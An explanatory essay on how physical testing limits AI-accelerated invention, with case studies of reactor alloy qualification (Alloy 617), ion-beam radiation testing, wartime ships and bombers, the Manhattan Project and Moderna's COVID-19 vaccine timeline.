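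Mixing also gets harder. A stirrer can blend a flask in about a second, but a large tank might take a minute, which leaves time for unwanted reactions near the pipe where an ingredient enters.

AI could anticipate both problems, since engineers already know how to calculate heat flow and mixing. Other faults are harder to foresee because the conditions that cause them don't exist in the lab. A chemist usually starts with pure ingredients and throws the leftovers away, while a plant uses cheaper ingredients that contain traces of other substances and recycles whatever hasn't reacted.

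Recycling can turn a tiny impurity into a serious one. Suppose each pass through the plant adds one unit of an impurity, and operators drain off 1 percent of the circulating liquid on each pass. The impurity builds up to 100 units, the level at which draining 1 percent removes as much as each pass adds. That much might ruin the catalyst that speeds up the reaction, even though a chemist might not notice a single unit on the bench.

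This is one reason companies build pilot plants, small versions of the whole process with recycling, ordinary ingredients and steel pipes. In the example, the impurity needs about 230 passes to reach 90 percent of its final level, which would take about 19 days if each pass took two hours. Clogged pipes and corroded steel may take months to show up. An AI that knew about the impurity could calculate the build-up instantly, but a pilot plant is most useful for finding impurities that nobody knew to include in the calculation.

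Engineers can avoid some of the trouble by running thousands of small reactors instead of one large one. The small reactors need more metal and pipework for each tonne of product, which is usually not worth the cost, but a company in a hurry might accept it if robots did the building and maintenance cheaply. Heat and mixing would then be much as they were on the bench, but the company would still have to find out what recycling does.

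### Could simulations replace the tests?

The protein program AlphaFold is a good reason to doubt claims that an experiment is unavoidable. Finding a protein's shape used to involve purifying the protein, growing a crystal of it and studying the crystal with X-rays. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concedes that in 2014 its writers would probably have expected automation to be slow because robots would struggle with all those steps. AlphaFold predicts the shape without them. A more intelligent system might find similar ways around other slow tests that people think are necessary.

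But AlphaFold learned from shapes that people had measured with the slow method, and many fields besides materials science have no such collection. Inference Magazine notes that laboratories record only a small fraction of the data they could, and that biologists rarely publish failed experiments. Knowledge about chip production is often secret or passed from one engineer to another. An AI-run economy could gather much better data, and would need to do so only once for many later products, but it would still have to run the experiments that produce the data, including the slow ones.

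Chip designers already rely on simulation more than almost any other engineers, yet most of their chips still need revision. One obstacle is computing speed. If a computer simulates 1,000 ticks of a chip's clock per second, simulating one second of a 1-gigahertz chip's operation takes about eleven and a half days. Specialised hardware is far faster, and AI could make better choices about which seconds to simulate. But a fault can also come from something the simulation leaves out, such as how a new insulating layer behaves next to copper. If nobody has measured that behaviour, running the simulation faster won't reveal the fault.

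### Testing every version at once

If a pump has ten yes-or-no design choices, engineers could settle them one at a time in ten cycles of building and testing, or build all 1,024 combinations and settle them in one cycle. Building every combination would be very wasteful today, but it might make sense if robots could build prototypes for almost nothing. With thirty choices, though, there are more than a billion combinations, so an AI would have to guess which ones are worth building.

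Chip designers could try something similar. If each design had a 5 percent chance of working, 20 different designs would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one that works. This assumes the chances are independent, which is too optimistic. If all 20 designs rely on the same mistaken belief about how much a material expands when heated, they will all fail.

Parallel tests also work only for questions that engineers know to ask in advance. When a pump cracks where nobody expected it to, engineers have to find out why and then test the fix in another cycle. With better designs and more prototypes, a product that needed ten cycles might need three. Getting down to one would require the first batch to include a fix for every unforeseen problem.

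Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the best-known believers in this approach, argues in an essay quoted by Inference Magazine that drug development could take about a year from start to finish, with massive parallel testing and only "a few tries". He expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Inference Magazine is more cautious, and mentions that a malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials. But because Amodei allows for the time that trials take, even he forecasts only a tenfold acceleration, far below the hundredfold at the low end of fast-takeoff forecasts.

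### More laboratories and larger samples

A richer economy can build more places to test things, but building them takes time. Inference Magazine estimates that if the ideas behind experiments were no better, the United States would need about 1.4 million medical scientists, instead of 146,000, to run ten times as many. They would need new buildings, which typically take a year or two to build. Advanced chip factories take three to five years.

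These figures are for an economy that depends on human workers. An industrial explosion could add laboratories much faster, which could greatly help products waiting for a free test stand but would make no difference to those already being tested.

Testing more valves also helps engineers find rare faults. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one valve in 10,000 is defective, they have to test about 30,000 and find none defective. Few companies could afford that for an expensive valve, but a highly automated factory might.

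Testing many copies at once doesn't reveal faults that take years to appear. If engineers run those 30,000 valves for a month, they gather 2,500 years of combined use, but no valve has run for more than a month. If the seals start to harden in their third year, every valve will pass the test. Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing with heat or heavier loads, as chipmakers do when they run sample chips hot for 1,000 hours. But they then have to know that the harsher conditions cause the same damage as ordinary use.

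As with Binder's short-lived solar panels, a fast-growing economy might skip some of these tests. If the number of valves doubles every year, only about 3 percent of them are more than five years old. A fault that takes five years to appear would affect only that small share, and factories could easily replace those valves. This is a better answer to slow tests than simulation or parallel testing, because it makes the result less important instead of trying to get it sooner. Skipping tests would be reckless for dams, nuclear reactors and airliners, where a single failure can kill a lot of people.

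### How long would one technology take?

All of this makes it risky to give a single figure for how much AI would speed up invention. A better drone and a better jet engine could be years apart even if the same AI designed both. In July 2026, Denain and Ho argued in their essay for Epoch AI that almost nobody estimates how long AI would need for a specific technology. They propose doing so in three steps:

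1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials, and launch them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how capable and fast they are, and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

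Most existing work addresses other questions. A growth model might predict a hundredfold rise in output without establishing whether AIs could build nanotechnology. Fruit fly populations can double within days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about how quickly factories could.

The closest work is exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to work out whether a future technology is feasible. Science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described a workable system of communication satellites about 19 years before one existed. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined an old probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could be ready within decades to start colonising the reachable universe. Denain and Ho want people to add explicit assumptions about AI to studies like these. They admit that they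 picked successful examples, and that the record might look worse with all the failures included.

Because it is hard to predict what a superintelligent AI would think of, Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If not, estimating how long they would take would show what was holding them back. Smarter AIs could fix a shortage of good first designs, but a long list of year-long tests would delay them almost as much as it would delay the expert-level ones.

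Binder's solar power system, the one public example that Denain and Ho know of, would still take a lot of work to develop. His 16-day doubling time doesn't include that development time. The battery's catalyst, for instance, has to last for a year, so one full-length test would take a year. If the catalyst failed in month eleven, testing an improved version might take another year, unless chemists found a reliable early sign of the failure.

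## Why does a new material take years to qualify, and how far can that be shortened?

A new material takes years to qualify largely because predictions of how it will age are hard to trust. A pipe in a nuclear power station, for example, may have to carry hot gas for 60 years. Engineers can't test a new alloy for that long before building the pipe, so they need shorter tests that predict how the alloy will age.

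A machine can measure a metal's current strength in minutes by pulling on a sample until it breaks, but a single sample can't show how much the metal varies. Steelmakers produce alloys in batches called heats, and slight differences in composition can make one heat weaker than another. To qualify a new steel called Alloy 709 for American reactors, researchers need data from at least three commercial heats, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2023). Designers then plan around the weaker samples rather than the average one.

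Heat changes a metal over time even when nothing pulls on it. Benz, Lillo and Wright kept samples of a nickel alloy at 650°C for about seven months (*Aging of Alloy 617 at 650 and 750°C*, 2013). New samples stretched by 62 percent before they broke, and the aged ones by 42 percent. The energy needed to break a sample with a sudden blow fell from more than 150 joules to about 60.

A steady load also damages a material through creep, a slow stretching that starts to matter in metals at about half their melting temperature. At 700°C, the same nickel alloy can briefly withstand a stress of 487 megapascals. (One megapascal is about the weight of 10 kilograms on every square centimetre.) *Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Case* (Wright, 2015) proposes allowing only 51 megapascals for 100,000 hours of service in a reactor. Parts near a reactor's core must also withstand radiation and corrosion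 by the coolant.

### Twelve years for an old alloy

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code listing the materials engineers may use in power plants and how much stress each can bear. In 2019 ASME approved a nickel alloy, Alloy 617, for high-temperature reactors, the first such addition in 30 years. Until then the code had allowed only five alloys in these reactors, none above about 750°C. Designers can use Alloy 617 up to 950°C.

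Alloy 617's manufacturer had developed it for jet engines, and engineers were already using it in fossil-fuel power stations. German researchers had tested 1,947 samples for creep for earlier reactor programmes. Supporters first applied for approval in 1992 but withdrew the application. Idaho National Laboratory's *Creep and Creep-Fatigue of Alloy 617 Weldments* explains that reviewers thought researchers knew too little about creep in the alloy's welds.

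The second attempt took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020). Some creep tests had to run for years because the code limits how far engineers can extrapolate from them. For reactors, they can generally assume a working life of about three times the longest test. Approval for 100,000 hours (11.4 years) therefore requires tests of about 33,000 hours (3.75 years). The team then spent another three years getting its proposal through a working group, a subgroup and a full committee, which met four times a year.

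The approval covers only 100,000 hours of service, or about 11.4 years, which is less time than the project took. *Review of Code Cases Permitting Use of Nickel-Based Alloy 617* (Brust, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2022) recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accept the approval with two conditions, one of which corrected a misprinted equation. The approval doesn't cover radiation or corrosion, so each reactor designer has to address those separately. Some testing has also continued. Idaho National Laboratory's *Effects of Notches on the Intermediate Creep-Rupture Life of Alloy 617 Weldment* describes creep tests of 8,000 to 20,000 hours on notched samples, which address NRC concerns that the approval didn't settle.

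The difficulty of testing metals explains only part of the 12 years. The committee had to revive a procedure that nobody had used since the 1990s. It also generally considers a new material only when a supplier asks for it, and few companies were building high-temperature reactors. The $15 million cost averages just $1.25 million a year, which suggests little urgency.

### Could a 12-week test replace a 57-year one?

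A plant that runs for 60 years needs much longer predictions. Kimura (2024), in *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel*, puts the working life of such a plant at 500,000 hours, or 57 years of continuous operation. If engineers can only extrapolate to three times the length of a test, they need tests that last almost 20 years.

The obvious shortcut is to make the test hotter, because creep speeds up steeply with temperature. Engineers often use a formula called the Larson-Miller relation to work out by how much:

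P = T(C + log t)

T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the number of hours until the metal breaks, and C is a constant, often about 20. The logarithm is to base 10. According to the formula, samples of a metal under the same stress have the same value of P at every temperature, so a short test at a high temperature can replace a longer one at a lower temperature.

Suppose a pipe has to last 500,000 hours, or 57 years, at 700°C, which is 973 kelvin. The logarithm of 500,000 is 5.70, so P is 973 × 25.70, or about 25,000. At 800°C, or 1,073 kelvin, the same P requires C + log t to be 23.3, so log t is 3.3 and t is about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks. A sample that survives 12 weeks at 800°C should therefore last 57 years at 700°C. At 900°C, the test would take less than a day.

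Engineers don't simply accept the 12-week test, partly because its result depends heavily on C. When Wright fitted the formula to 296 samples of Alloy 617, the best value of C was 17.39 instead of 20. With that value, a sample that survives 2,000 hours at 800°C would be expected to last only about 270,000 hours at 700°C, or roughly 30 years.

More seriously, the formula assumes the metal ages the same way at both temperatures. Yamasaki, Mitsuhara and Nakashima (2017), in *Deformation Microstructure and Fracture Behavior in Creep-Exposed Alloy 617*, tested the alloy at 700, 750 and 800°C. The formula fitted their breaking times well, with C at 20. But at 700°C the samples broke after stretching by less than 10 percent, whereas one at 800°C stretched by 61 percent. At the lower temperature, many more tiny particles had formed inside the metal's crystals and made them harder to deform. Cavities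 between the crystals broke the metal at both temperatures, but they grew differently.

A test that is too hot can miss such particles. Benz and colleagues found that the particles changed how Alloy 617 crept at 750°C, and that none formed above that temperature. But Yamasaki and colleagues found some at 800°C, in metal from a different manufacturer. The highest useful test temperature may therefore vary between batches.

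Two of Yamasaki's samples, both carrying 200 megapascals, show how large the error can be. One lasted 1,866 hours at 750°C, from which the formula predicts about 29,000 hours at 700°C. The other, tested at 700°C, broke after 10,068 hours. Individual results vary a lot (in the same experiments, a sample carrying 140 megapascals outlasted one carrying 130), so two samples prove little. But if a prediction of 57 years were wrong by the same factor, the pipe would fail in about its twentieth year.

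Errors like this have caused failures. In June 2004, steam leaked from a pipe at an operating power station. Investigators concluded that the steel's creep strength was lower than engineers had estimated when they set the permitted stress. Kimura reports that Japan then lowered the permitted stress and has revised it several times since.

### Radiation damage in days

Heating a sample doesn't reproduce radiation damage, so speeding up tests for it requires a different method. In a reactor core, neutrons knock the metal's atoms out of place, which can make the metal brittle and create cavities that cause it to swell. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times each atom is knocked out of place. Parts of some advanced reactors must survive 200 or more.

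Test reactors would need more than a decade to do this much damage to some parts, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *New approach to qualifying nuclear reactor components rolling out* (2026). Was, Field and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Deployment of Advanced Reactors*, call the traditional route impractical in the near term, partly because test reactors are scarce. They use beams of ions (charged atoms) instead, which can do the same damage in a few days. ASME's *Ion Beams Speed Qualification for Nuclear Materials* describes the method:

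1. An accelerator fires heavy ions at the sample, usually of an element that the alloy already contains. They do damage about 1,000 times faster than a reactor.
2. The researchers keep the sample hotter than it would be in the reactor. At such a high rate of damage, the defects would otherwise cancel out before they could gather into the larger features that form in a reactor.
3. A second accelerator adds helium, because neutrons turn some of a metal's atoms into helium, which forms bubbles.
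4. The researchers measure the cavities and other features under an electron microscope, and compare them with those in samples from a real reactor.

This is the kind of shortcut that believers in fast invention expect AI to find. It avoids a wait of ten years or more that looked unavoidable, at about a thousandth of the cost. But the shortcut has taken a long time to prove. Was and his colleagues noticed in 1989 that ions could reproduce a type of radiation damage, and the method is still going through approval by ASTM, which sets industry standards. Once the method is established, researchers won't need to repeat most of that work for each new material.

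Researchers have so far demonstrated the full method on two very different alloys. They still have to show that it works for others, and the most convincing check requires samples that have spent years in a reactor, which an entirely new alloy won't have. The ions also penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, so researchers can't pull on a normal bar of damaged metal. Instead, they press a tiny tip into the surface and calculate the strength from that. A few days under the beam also can't reveal what decades of creep or corrosion would do.

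Reactor developers therefore still test materials with neutrons. In a recently finished three-year programme, Kairos Power and its supplier prepared nearly 3,000 graphite samples and tested them to destruction. Nuclear Engineering International reports that tests of the graphite under radiation are continuing in a Dutch reactor. Each supplier makes nuclear graphite differently, so a developer that chose another grade would have to test that one too.

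### Printed steel and computer models

A new way of making an old material can raise the same questions as a new material. Engineers already use 316H stainless steel in high-temperature reactors. A 3D printer can make parts from 316H powder by melting one thin layer at a time with a laser. The printed steel can have the same composition as ordinary 316H, but it cools very differently, which changes its internal structure.

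Data on ordinary steel can therefore be misleading. Manufacturers can also press hot powder into a solid part without melting it. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) notes that 316 steel made this way withstands combined creep and repeated loading less well than traditionally made 316 steel.

The US Department of Energy is using printed 316H as a test case for faster qualification. Slides from the NRC's *Public Meeting on Accelerated Material Qualification* (2025) describe a plan that starts with fairly conventional testing and gradually relies more on sensors, small samples and computer models. The sensors monitor the metal as the printer lays it down, so engineers can spot defects in each part. Argonne National Laboratory's *Updated ASME design correlations and qualification plan* also explores using machine learning to help extrapolate creep test results. The first goal is approval for 100,000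 hours.

The programme has to show that different printers make the same steel, and that short tests predict how the steel behaves in long ones. Showing that the printers match may be as difficult as showing that the short tests are predictive. *Qualification Framework Evaluations, Status Quo, and Recommendations* (van Rooyen, Enderlin and colleagues, 2023) lists variation between machines among the main obstacles to qualifying printed parts.

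At the NRC meeting, the Electric Power Research Institute suggested a way to reduce testing for parts that a machine builds up from melted wire. Engineers would treat the whole part as if it were a weld. They would start with the stress that the code permits for ordinary steel and lower it by a safety factor, which they could relax as results from longer tests came in. The part would be heavier than necessary, but its owner could use it years sooner.

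Better models might save more time. Messner (2026), in *Accelerating the Qualification of New Structural Materials for High Temperature Nuclear Reactors*, reports case studies in which models based on physics and machine learning could cut the required tests to a quarter of their length. The models might also reduce the number of tests by a factor of ten or more. Running fewer tests would save a lot of money but less time, since laboratories can run many creep tests at once.

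Researchers can test such models without waiting 20 years. They can give a model only the early results for an old steel and see whether it predicts the long tests that laboratories have already finished. However, Wright found that many earlier tests of Alloy 617 survived only as tables, without the curves that show how each sample stretched over time, which makes those records less useful. A model that did well on old steels could also miss a type of failure that none of them had. That risk is higher with an unusual alloy than with a slightly improved one.

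### Approval for a few years at a time

Another way to shorten the wait is to approve a material for a limited period and keep testing it while people use it. *Code Qualification of Alloy 709 for High Temperature Reactor Applications* describes a plan to seek approval first for 100,000 hours, then 300,000, then 500,000, as test results become available.

This could let a plant start 15 years earlier, although the tests would take just as long. Under the threefold rule, the plant could start running after 3.8 years of tests, with approval to use the material for 11.4 years. By the end of that period, laboratory samples would have been under test for about 15 years, long enough to support a total life of 45 years. Four years later, they would support the full 57 years.

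The plant's owner would be taking a risk, because the tests could reveal a problem in year ten. That risk is tolerable for a heat exchanger that workers or robots can replace, but much less so for the vessel that holds the core. Inspections reduce the risk if inspectors can reach the part. At the NRC meeting, the reactor company TerraPower pointed out that parts are difficult to reach in reactors where they sit in a pool of liquid metal.

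Inspections also don't remove the need to understand the material. *Accelerated Deployment of Novel Materials Based on Reliability Integrity Management* proposes that applicants set a reliability target for each part, then show how its visible condition relates to its chance of failing and that inspections would catch serious damage in time. Inspections can easily manage a crack that grows slowly for years, but inspecting more often won't help if the material breaks without visible warning.

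Regulators haven't fully accepted faster qualification. The NRC was considering whether to write guidance on it when it held its 2025 meeting, but a later NRC list of possible projects marks that work as closed, with no completion date.

### How much of the wait is a choice?

The limit on extrapolation depends partly on physics and partly on a decision about risk. Metals can age differently after 20 years than after two, but no physical law makes a prediction safe at three times the length of a test and unsafe at four. Wright notes that for non-nuclear pressure vessels, the same code lets engineers use 10,000-hour tests to support 100,000 hours of service. The table shows how long the longest test would have to be under different rules.

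| How far engineers may extrapolate | For 100,000 hours of service | For 500,000 hours of service |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.4 years | 57 years |
| Threefold (the usual limit for reactors) | 3.8 years | 19 years |
| Fivefold (the most that reactor rules allow) | 2.3 years | 11.4 years |
| Tenfold (as for non-nuclear vessels) | 1.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Threefold, with Messner's models shortening tests by a factor of four | 1 year | 4.8 years |

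By this estimate, only about one of Alloy 617's 12 years went to testing that the more relaxed rule would also have required. Extra caution about reactors added a little over two and a half years. The other eight or so went to planning, shorter tests, analysis and committee votes, much of which AI could speed up, or to waiting for money. This division is rough because some tests could begin only after researchers had learned from earlier ones.

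A case from the NRC meeting shows that an application can be prepared quickly when the data already exist. The reactor company Radiant wanted to use bolts made of a steel called A286 at higher temperatures than the reactor code allowed. In three months, it used creep records from a Japanese institute to prepare an application covering 100,000 hours of service. ASME's committees still had to review the application. Radiant could look up the results of creep tests that had taken years, but no such records exist for a truly new alloy.

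The physics matters more for a service life of 57 years. Even the tenfold rule would require almost six years of testing, and engineers have less reason to trust the rule over such a long period.

Engineers can also compensate for uncertainty by making parts thicker. In Yamasaki's tests at 700°C, samples under 350 megapascals of stress lasted about 120 hours on average, while one under 200 lasted more than 80 times as long. Making a part 75 percent thicker lowers the stress by about the same proportion, from 350 to 200. An economy with very cheap steel might therefore build thick pipes sooner instead of waiting to find out how thin they could safely be. But thicker walls don't prevent radiation damage, and they slow the flow of heat. This is a serious drawback in a heat exchanger, the main use reactor designers had in mind for Alloy 617.

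### Short lives and cheap failures

For a machine that only has to last a year, engineers could test the materials for the full year, or for four months if they were willing to extrapolate threefold, rather than collect 57 years of evidence. They could also put the materials under more stress. At 700°C, Wright's draft allows Alloy 617 to carry 76 megapascals for 10,000 hours, a little over a year, but only 51 megapascals for 100,000 hours.

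Short-lived equipment has to be very quick to replace, though. In the two-product economy of steel and machines, the stock of machines grew by 70 percent a year when a tenth of them wore out annually. If the machines lasted only a year on average, the factories couldn't replace those that wore out. The plastic solar films in Binder's redesigned power system avoid this problem because within days they would generate as much energy as it took to make them.

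For most machinery, a life of about five years would be a better compromise. If a fifth of the machines wore out each year, the two-product economy's doubling time would rise only from 12 months to 14. Under the threefold rule, materials for those machines would need 20 months of testing. That is much shorter than 19 years, but the number of factories would still more than double before the new material was ready.

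The amount of testing also depends on what happens if a part breaks. NASA sorts printed parts by the consequences of failure, and van Rooyen and colleagues recommend that the nuclear industry do the same, so that less critical parts can have lighter tests. The code already makes a similar distinction between types of equipment. It allowed more than 150 materials in non-nuclear pressure vessels at a time when it allowed only five alloys in high-temperature reactors. Alloy 617 was therefore an established material for coal plants long before it was one for reactors.

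In consumer electronics, a new material can become a product quickly. In 1964, chemists at General Telephone & Electronics reported a red phosphor, a powder that glows when electrons hit it, made from yttrium, vanadium and europium. It was much brighter than existing red phosphors, and by 1965 manufacturers were putting it in colour televisions. They already had factories that coated screens with powders, and could measure a new powder's brightness in minutes. If the red had faded after a few years, it would have annoyed customers without hurting anyone.

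Many materials in an industrial explosion would be more like the phosphor than a reactor pipe. A robot's outer shell, a phone battery or a warehouse conveyor belt can fail without killing anyone, and its owner can replace it. Qualifying materials for these products might take weeks or months. It would still take years for dams, reactor vessels and aircraft engines unless people accepted more risk.

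The loss from waiting for a new material depends on how good the older one is. Without Alloy 617, reactor designers could still build plants that ran at 750°C instead of 950°C. If such a plant gives off its waste heat at 25°C, it can in theory turn at most 71 percent of its heat into electricity, compared with 76 percent for the hotter one. Real plants do worse than either figure, but the comparison suggests that a power company waiting for the alloy loses about 6 percent of its possible output. The loss is greater for a chemical plant that needs heat above 750°C, because the cooler reactor can't supply it at all.

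## How fast did new designs arrive when money and talent were plentiful?

Emergencies are a better guide than Alloy 617's 12 years to what people can do in a hurry. In an emergency, governments spend freely, move good people onto one job and accept risks they would normally refuse.

### A borrowed ship and a new bomber

In late 1940 German submarines and raiders were sinking British merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them, so Britain ordered 60 ships from new American yards. The U.S. Maritime Administration's *The Emergency Shipbuilding Program* explains that these ships used an old type of steam engine because gears for modern turbines were scarce and building the ships quickly mattered more than how fast they sailed. On 3 January 1941 President Roosevelt announced 200 more ships, this time for the United States, which became known as the Liberty ships. The Maritime Commission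 based them on the British design because rough plans already existed. It switched the fuel from coal to oil, moved the crew into a single block amidships, and changed little else.

The builders delivered the first one, the Patrick Henry, on 30 December 1941, just under a year after the announcement, and that year included setting up shipyards. According to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, work on the British ships began while the yards were still being built. The Patrick Henry took eight months from keel laying to delivery, and later ships took about six weeks on average. By 1945 the United States had built over 2,600.

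The B-29 bomber took much longer. It weighed twice as much as the existing B-17 and had a pressurised cabin, remotely controlled guns and a new engine. The US Army signed a contract for experimental models on 6 September 1940. The first one flew two years later, and Boeing delivered the first production aircraft in July 1943, 34 months after the contract. B-29s first bombed Japan on 15 June 1944, 45 months after the contract. Counting that raid as useful output is generous, since only 47 of the 68 planes that took off reached the target, and they did little damage.

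This was fairly normal for a warplane. *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces (AAF), reports that planes rarely took less than three years to go from conception to combat and often took five or more. Every aircraft the AAF fought with was in production or development before Pearl Harbor.

But a bomber is more complicated than a cargo ship whether or not its design is new, so engines make a fairer comparison. In 1940 the Army arranged for Packard, a car company, to build Britain's Merlin aircraft engine. Packard redrew the plans to suit American factories and began production in 1941. The B-29's engine, the Wright R-3350, first ran in 1937 and was still overheating in 1944.

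Neglect accounts for some of those seven years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012), the manufacturer put the R-3350 aside for years to concentrate on engines it already sold in large numbers. An economy with plenty of engineers wouldn't have had to choose between them. But neglect was only part of the problem, because the engine kept failing after it had become a national priority.

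### Building the factory before the plane had flown

The U.S. Army Air Forces had ordered 1,644 B-29s by September 1942, the month the plane first flew. Boeing had broken ground on a factory for it in Wichita, Kansas, 15 months earlier, and three more plants followed in other states.

This saved a lot of time. If Boeing had waited for the first flight before starting on the Wichita plant, and everything else had slipped by the same 15 months, the first raid on Japan would have come in September 1945, after the surrender. (The real delay might have been shorter, because later aircraft would have needed fewer repairs.)

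This speed left many aircraft unfinished. Engines failed or caught fire during test flights, and in February 1943 a burning prototype crashed into a Seattle meat-packing plant, killing everyone on board and 20 people on the ground. Ortensie reports in *FLASHBACK*, an Air Force history, that only 16 of the 97 B-29s built by January 1944 were serviceable. Engineers kept changing the design during production, so new planes went straight from the factories to modification centres for the latest changes. In March 1944, hundreds of extra workers went to Kansas, where crews replaced skin panels, rudders and thousands of electrical connections in the snow. They had 150 aircraft ready by mid-April.

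The government spent $100 million on 21 modification centres for all types of aircraft, according to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history. *The Production Record* also says the B-29 in effect had its service testing in combat. The AAF still had to go through the slow tests, but now failures killed crews in combat. Engine trouble brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

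The Liberty ships also developed a serious fault late, although their design was mostly borrowed. American yards welded the hulls, whereas British yards had traditionally riveted them. Some hulls cracked in cold water, and a few ships broke in two. Investigators blamed steel that turned brittle in the cold and square hatch corners that concentrated stress. A crack in a riveted ship often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded ship it can run around the hull. As with 3D-printed steel, a new way of making a familiar product had introduced a new kind of failure. But most Liberty ships sailed throughout the war, and yards could strengthen the corners without starting again. It is usually easier to fix a weak spot in a known design than to make a new kind of engine reliable for the first time.

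The AAF also paid for a second bomber in case the B-29 failed. It ordered experimental models of Consolidated's B-32 on the same day as the B-29, and both first flew in the same month. The B-32 needed a redesign, and only 15 saw combat, at the end of the war. In 1942, government aerodynamics experts had predicted that it would fail, which Consolidated greatly resented. If someone with authority had believed them, their analysis could have saved two years of work.

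### Several routes to an atomic bomb

When the United States set out to build an atomic bomb, nobody knew the best way to make the explosive. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and separating it from the rest is hard because both behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes work in early 1942 on three separation methods (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnets) and on reactors that would make plutonium instead.

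The project soon dropped centrifuges and later added a method based on heat. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* notes that three enrichment technologies ran in parallel at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plants were meant as insurance, but none could produce enough highly enriched uranium in time on its own, so in 1945 engineers connected them in a chain. The heat-based plant enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnets completed the enrichment.

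Pursuing these routes was expensive because they needed factories as well as ideas. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion through 1945. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, cost $74 million, and separately listed research and development cost $70 million. Together those are less than 8 percent of the total, so even for people, trying many ideas on paper is cheap compared with building factories. Uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge took 63 percent, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*.

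Some steps still had to wait for others. Ord (2022), in a study of the bomb's prerequisites, observes that several routes could lead to success in some areas, but in others every step was necessary. For example, physicists ran the first reactor in December 1942, and a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started in November 1943. In spring 1944, Los Alamos received samples from the pilot reactor and found that they contained a kind of plutonium that splits spontaneously. The planned bomb, which fired one piece of plutonium at another like a gun, would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react.

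The laboratory abandoned that design in July 1944 and concentrated on implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides with explosives. The large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, began running in September. The first test explosion came in July 1945, almost three years after the Army set up the project.

Better thinking might have saved some of that time. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned in 1943 that the troublesome kind of plutonium might form, so the laboratory could have worked harder on implosion from the beginning. But its scientists couldn't measure how bad the problem was until a reactor had made the samples, and having more physicists wouldn't have changed that.

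The uranium bomb, by contrast, went into use without a full test. Its gun mechanism was simple enough for the scientists to trust their calculations and tests of the parts, and they had too little uranium to spare for a full test. The other design used that summer could not safely skip this step. More capable AIs might improve theory enough for many products that now need a final test to go without one.

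### Two days of design

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna finalised its vaccine's design two days later, as Gigafact's *Did Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days?* confirms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared.

Those two days relied on ten years of earlier work. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give cells instructions for making a viral protein, which the immune system can then learn to recognise. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, testified in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2021) that the company had raised over $5 billion in the previous decade, had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, and already knew which protein to use. It had also made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the previous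 two years. The vaccine was a new product made by a method that Moderna had mostly worked out, although nobody had yet used it on a large scale.

The table shows how long each stage of the 342 days took. The last column is an estimate of how long each stage might have taken with unlimited staff, perfect preparation and the same biology.

| Stage | Days in 2020 | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine (to 13 January) | 2 | 0 |
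| Making and checking the first batch, and preparing the first trial (to 16 March) | 63 | 42 |
| Early trials, and preparing the large one (to 27 July) | 133 | 42 |
| Large trial, and preparing the application (to 30 November) | 126 | 96 |
| FDA review (to 18 December) | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 342 | 183 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Shortening the 133 days between the first injection and the start of the large trial would have saved the most time. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, and a full response takes about two weeks to appear after the second dose, so early trials needed about six weeks to show one. The company announced encouraging results from eight volunteers on 18 May. The large trial began ten weeks later, partly because Moderna first had to expand production, run a medium-sized trial and arrange 99 trial sites.

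Recruiting, waiting for infections and watching for side effects overlapped in the large trial. *Moderna Timeline*, from Flagship Pioneering, the firm that founded Moderna, shows recruitment running from 27 July into October, slowing in September to include more people from minority groups. Meanwhile, the first volunteers were waiting for their second dose. An infection counted only if it began at least 14 days after that dose, so no case could count before 7 September.

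The trial needed 151 cases for its final analysis. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) records 95 by 7 November, 90 of them in people who had received a placebo. Two weeks later there were 196. Cases rose quickly because more volunteers had passed the 14-day mark and the epidemic was getting worse.

The FDA also wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their second dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine usually start within six weeks. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* criticises this rule, which made the trials very likely to run until November even if the vaccine had been shown to work sooner. The article also says doubling the number of participants would halve a trial's expected length, but this would shorten only the wait for infections, not the four weeks between doses or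 the two months of follow-up.

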